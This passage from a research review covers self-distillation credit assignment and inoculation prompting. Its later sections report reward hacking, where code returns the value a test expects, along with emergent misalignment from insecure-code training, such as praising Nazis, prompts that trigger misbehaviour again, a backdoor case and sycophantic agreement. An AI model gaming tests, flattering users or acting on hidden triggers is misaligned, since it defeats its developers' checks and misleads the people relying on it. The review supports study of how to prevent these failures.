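The method of combining the three kinds of feedback can change the direction of the update. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2. With the full solution in view, the teacher gives it 0.8, perhaps because the solution happens to contain that word. With either of the other two kinds of feedback, the teacher gives it 0.05. The average probability is 0.3, so a student trained towards it would write the token more often. But the three advantages are +1.39, -1.39 and -1.39, and their average is -0.46.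 *AVSD* uses the average advantage to set the direction, so one kind of feedback can't easily outweigh the other two. Once the direction is set, strong support from one kind can change the size of the update but can't reverse it.

The steps before the first error in a wrong answer may deserve credit, so a positive advantage there is not always a mistake. Other methods differ in how far they trust the teacher to identify these steps. *CAST* (2026) found that the tokens the teacher favoured in wrong attempts were a comparatively noisy guide. It uses the final answer to set the overall direction of credit and allows only limited positive credit in wrong attempts. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) decides whether each step should gain or lose credit without using the teacher, then uses the teacher only to divide that credit among the words in the step.

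*Using Experience Twice* (2026) gives the teacher more influence by adding the self-distillation advantage, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the GRPO advantage. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token in a failed attempt with a GRPO advantage of -0.58 and a self-distillation advantage of +1.5 ends up with +0.17. Training then reinforces a good step if the teacher is right, but a bad one if the teacher is wrong. More cautious methods that only rescale the GRPO advantage get no training signal from it when all eight attempts fail, because it is then zero.

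### Feedback from an agent's surroundings

Agents that use software get feedback, such as error messages and the results of their commands, without a critic. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-distillation can use this feedback. The table shows how often, in percent, two Qwen models succeeded at simulated customer-service tasks given four tries.

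| Training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 35.7 |
| Self-distillation with the results of actions | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| Self-distillation with results, correct information and success labels | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| GRPO with rewards | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| Self-distillation plus predicting the results | 38.7 | 43.2 |

Putting the feedback in view helped only slightly, and adding the correct information and success labels made both models worse than with no training. This is further evidence that more accurate feedback doesn't necessarily improve credit assignment.

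The models learned much more when they also practised predicting how their surroundings would respond to each action. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the teacher. Without the prediction practice, the smaller model succeeded in 30.1% of tasks even when it acted as the teacher and could see the feedback, so it had little to pass on to the student. With the practice, the teacher succeeded in 46.7%. An error message contains no corrected step to copy, so the teacher has to understand what the message implies about the action. Prediction practice alone, however, reduced the smaller model's success rate to 20.1%.

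### Credit from verdicts on whole answers

All of these methods give the model extra information during training. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026), Nikulkov tried to recover credit for each token from preference labels alone. An ordinary reward model's scores partway through an answer are meaningless, so Nikulkov trained one to predict its own final score after any token.

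If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\sum_k (r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k (r_k - r_{k+1})^2.$$

Training holds the later score in each bracket fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. The average minimizes a squared penalty, so $r_k$ approaches the average final score of answers that begin with the same $k$ tokens. The change $r_k - r_{k-1}$ then estimates how much token $k$ raised the answer's expected final score. This is close to the definition of credit given at the start, with token $k$ compared to the words that usually appear in its place.

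In one example, a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The reward model's score dropped sharply at that token and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. When shown the first halves of two answers, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer only 52.0% of the time. The new training raised this to 74.3%. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on complete answers hardly changed.

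The method is much less reliable at finding errors in mathematics. On ProcessBench, a test of locating mistakes in solutions, an 8-billion-parameter version trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method of this kind. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. That model was nine times as large, so the labels don't account for the whole difference, but the gap suggests that judgments of individual steps still provide a lot of information that final answers don't.

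The scores also measure how well an answer is likely to turn out, which can differ from whether a step is correct. If writers in the training data usually notice and fix a certain mistake, making it will hardly lower the score. Nikulkov warns that the changes in score at single tokens may be too noisy to use as rewards, and suggests adding them up over a sentence or a step.

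## Instructions that tell a model what its reward is for

A developer who can't improve the feedback can still change the instruction given before the output. Suppose a coding model returns the exact answer a test checks for without solving the problem, and the test program gives it full reward. The rewarded code violates the instruction if the user asked for code that works in general, but follows it if the instruction said the code only needed to pass the test.

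Inoculation prompting uses this difference. During training, the developer uses the prompts to request an unwanted feature that the training data contain, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Researchers usually call such a feature a trait, because they want to know whether it will appear in the model's other outputs.

Most of the experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. This is equivalent to a REINFORCE update that gives every token in the examples an advantage of 1, so training reinforces both the wanted and unwanted traits.

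### Capital letters without Spanish

Two groups published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 school-level maths problems and had a language model write the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on these answers. The copies differed only in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. One copy had a neutral prompt, one had a prompt saying that it always responds in Spanish, and one had a prompt saying that it always speaks in capitals.

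The researchers then tested the copies with two prompts that requested neither trait. The table shows the percentage of answers that had exactly one of the two traits.

| Prompt during training | Plain test prompt: English in capitals | Plain test prompt: Spanish without capitals | "Be concise" added: English in capitals | "Be concise" added: Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
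| Requests Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Requests capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The copy trained with the neutral prompt learned both traits together, so it scored close to zero in every column. The other two copies mostly showed the trait their prompt had not requested, although no training example contained English in capitals or Spanish in ordinary letters. The copy trained with a request for Spanish was less consistent, since its score more than doubled when the test prompt asked for brevity. With GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, the requested trait almost disappeared at test time, but asking for Spanish also weakened the capitals.

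### Code that passes only the visible test

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could still learn a useful skill from bad examples. They used programming problems that each showed one test, and replaced every solution with code that returned the value the test expected. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on these solutions. They counted a new solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

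Four versions of the training prompt encouraged hacking, for example with an instruction to write code that works on the given test and fails on other inputs. The researchers compared these with a neutral prompt and with four unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#. They also trained a model with the neutral prompt and asked it for a general solution only at test time.

All four requests led to more correct solutions and fewer hacks than neutral training, even when the neutrally trained model was asked for a general solution. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. The researchers think the examples taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions without teaching it to hack. The unrelated instructions were much less effective, so a difference between the training and test prompts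 can't alone explain the result.

Another of their experiments used restaurant reviews with a spurious feature. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and other reviews always had low ones, while the test data had the opposite pattern. Adding a sentence about the higher ratings for ambiance to the training prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of this pattern. A similar sentence about food or shoe size did much worse. The added sentence helped when it named the right feature, as comments did in the collecting game.

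### Why a request can weaken learning

Both groups explain the effect by how much is left for the model to learn. Fine-tuning raises a token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after a request for Spanish, the increase is proportional to 0.999 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The request doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

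Unlike the inferring dog, the model doesn't have to work out what its teacher meant. The explanation also fits Turner's account of reward, in which training strengthens whatever produced the output, because obeying the request is part of what produced it here.

Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let $T_0$ be how often the original model shows a trait without the request, $T_s$ how often it does so with the request, and $T^*$ how often the trait appears in the training data. If training with the request makes the model match the data, then the rate once the request is gone is

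$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the request.

Suppose every training example is a hack, and the original model never hacks unprompted but hacks 80% of the time when asked to. With $k = 1$, the trained model will hack 20% of the time, compared with 100% after ordinary training. Suppose also that valid syntax, which we want the model to learn, appears in 30% of the original model's answers and 90% of the examples. If asking for hacks doesn't affect syntax, the share of answers with valid syntax will rise by the full 60 points.

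The formula also predicts when a wanted trait will be lost. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini learned from answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt included an instruction to be brief, the model became almost as playful as after ordinary training but hardly briefer. In a second test, the researchers wanted the model to learn empathy without playfulness. An instruction to be playful prevented it from learning either, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic, which left little empathy to learn. Across 32 comparisons in these tests, $k$ was usually close to 1.

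### Evidence for and against this explanation

If the explanation is right, the more strongly a request elicits a trait before training, the better it should protect against that trait. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 for elicitation and protection in four settings.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing what a model had learned to associate with a phrase. They first taught Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. With a neutral training prompt, the model began to speak German even as Bob, but with "You are Alice" as the training prompt, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, training with "You are Alice" did not stop German from spreading to other prompts. Since the phrase was the same, its effect must have depended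 on what the model had already learned about Alice. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with Alice and capital letters.

They also tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, training on code with hidden security flaws can lead a model to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this, and so did a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. A placebo prompt with much of the same wording but no mention of errors didn't help.

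One of Wichers and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the formula. None of their requests made the original Qwen 2 base model hack, so $T_s$ was zero and the formula predicts no protection, but the requests still protected it. The researchers point out that a base model follows instructions poorly, which explains why it didn't hack on request but not why the requests protected it. The model may have learned early in training to hack after the request, which would have left less pressure to learn to hack in general.

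### Traits tied to the training prompt

A trained model may also show a trait less because the test prompt no longer resembles the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. The model learns everything in the data but shows it mainly when some fixed part of the training prompt is present. In the formula, $k$ would be small. Conditionalization suppresses wanted traits as well as unwanted ones.

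They repeated or extended seven of the earlier experiments, adding prompts unrelated to either trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In some experiments, these irrelevant prompts suppressed traits too, and one significantly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better, which conditionalization doesn't predict.

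Rewording the request gives a second test, because a model can't tie a trait to one fixed sentence if it sees thousands of versions. In one experiment, a fixed request almost eliminated the wanted trait, and rewording it brought that trait back while the unwanted one stayed low. In most of the other experiments, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it removed all of the benefit.

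Riché and Warncke raise another problem with this last experiment. Of the two requests they tried, only the one that described the insecure code itself worked. A request that already produces everything in the training data leaves the model nothing to learn, so its success is poor evidence of selective learning.

They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they can't say how much. They used weaker models than Tan and colleagues and ran each training condition only once, so individual results may be due to chance. The placebo prompts and the Alice experiment are still good evidence that the meaning of the request matters. Both explanations may be true, since a request that elicits a trait probably makes it easier for the model to associate the trait with the request.

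### Rewarded exploits that affected other conduct

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team used reinforcement learning to train models on the coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its own products. Models that discovered exploits went on to behave badly in unrelated situations, although they were rewarded only for passing tests and nobody had shown them how to misbehave in those situations.

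The exploit code passed the tests but went against what the developers wanted, and the reward didn't separate these two features. A model that becomes more willing to go against the developers' wishes will earn the same reward on these tasks as one that learns a trick about tests, but the first model may also act on that willingness elsewhere.

The researchers then told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. An exploit still earned reward, but it no longer went against the instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the misalignment. By contrast, when MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model ordinary training on people's preferences afterwards, it remained misaligned in some contexts.

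Attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to exploit tests and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks without becoming misaligned more broadly. It did little more than seek reward where that was fairly easy. Anthropic's training had also included synthetic documents (texts written for the training), which may have contributed to the spread. The harm from rewarding an exploit therefore seems to depend on the model and on the rest of its training.

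### Prompts that bring the trait back

After inoculation, a model can still show the unwanted trait when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then asked it unrelated questions. The model behaved badly under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so under the same prompts.

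Another of their experiments shows that the triggers can be unpredictable. The training data included 90 answers about personal matters that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of them made the claim at most 1% of the time.

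When the training prompt was restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked much better, and the claim then returned only under very similar prompts.

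These models imitated answers from other sources, but a model in reinforcement learning writes its own. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the answers, the training prompt later led to misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's result may therefore be less prone to leakage than the fine-tuning experiments suggest, but it probably still has some.

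A direct request is a weaker test than a harmless prompt, because many models will misbehave when told to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) corrects for this by measuring a trigger's strength as

$$\big[T(\text{trained},P) - T(\text{trained},N)\big] - \big[T(\text{original},P) - T(\text{original},N)\big],$$

where $P$ is the suspected trigger and $N$ a neutral prompt. If a request raises the rate of a trait from 0% to 40% in the trained model and from 0% to 30% in the original, training accounts for only 10 points.

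### Adding a few clean examples

Standard inoculation adds a request for the unwanted trait to every example, so the model never sees the wanted trait without that request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) left the request off only the 5% of examples that had the wanted trait and not the unwanted one. They gave these clean examples varied prompts instead, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

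They tried this on six pairs of traits, such as French with capital letters and technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. The unwanted trait leaked less than with standard inoculation in all six pairs, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples without removing the request from their prompts helped less, so changing the prompt had an effect beyond that of repetition.

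The method depends on identifying the clean examples correctly. Leakage rose substantially when the researchers put faulty examples among the clean ones, but hardly changed when they attached the request to clean examples, so it is safer to treat doubtful examples as faulty. The method doesn't remove the unwanted trait, which still appears when somebody asks for it.

### Naming the trait in advance

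Inoculation requires developers to ask for the unwanted trait, so they have to know what it is beforehand. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with signs that longer training can weaken the protection inoculation gives. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

A general description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model only on odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the "malicious, evil" prompt still reduced emergent misalignment. They also inoculated a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, by mentioning "an unusual token" without saying which one. General permission might work even better in reinforcement learning, where it precedes each output and so could cover exploits nobody foresaw.

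Small errors in describing the reward can make an instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it with praise. This taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced such agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Asking the model to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement, so it targeted the wrong feature.

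Even when inoculation suppresses agreement, the model may not learn to correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, tested inoculated models on a version of this maths test rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, and found that they rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer. In Wichers and colleagues' training data the user was always right, so the model had no corrections to learn from.
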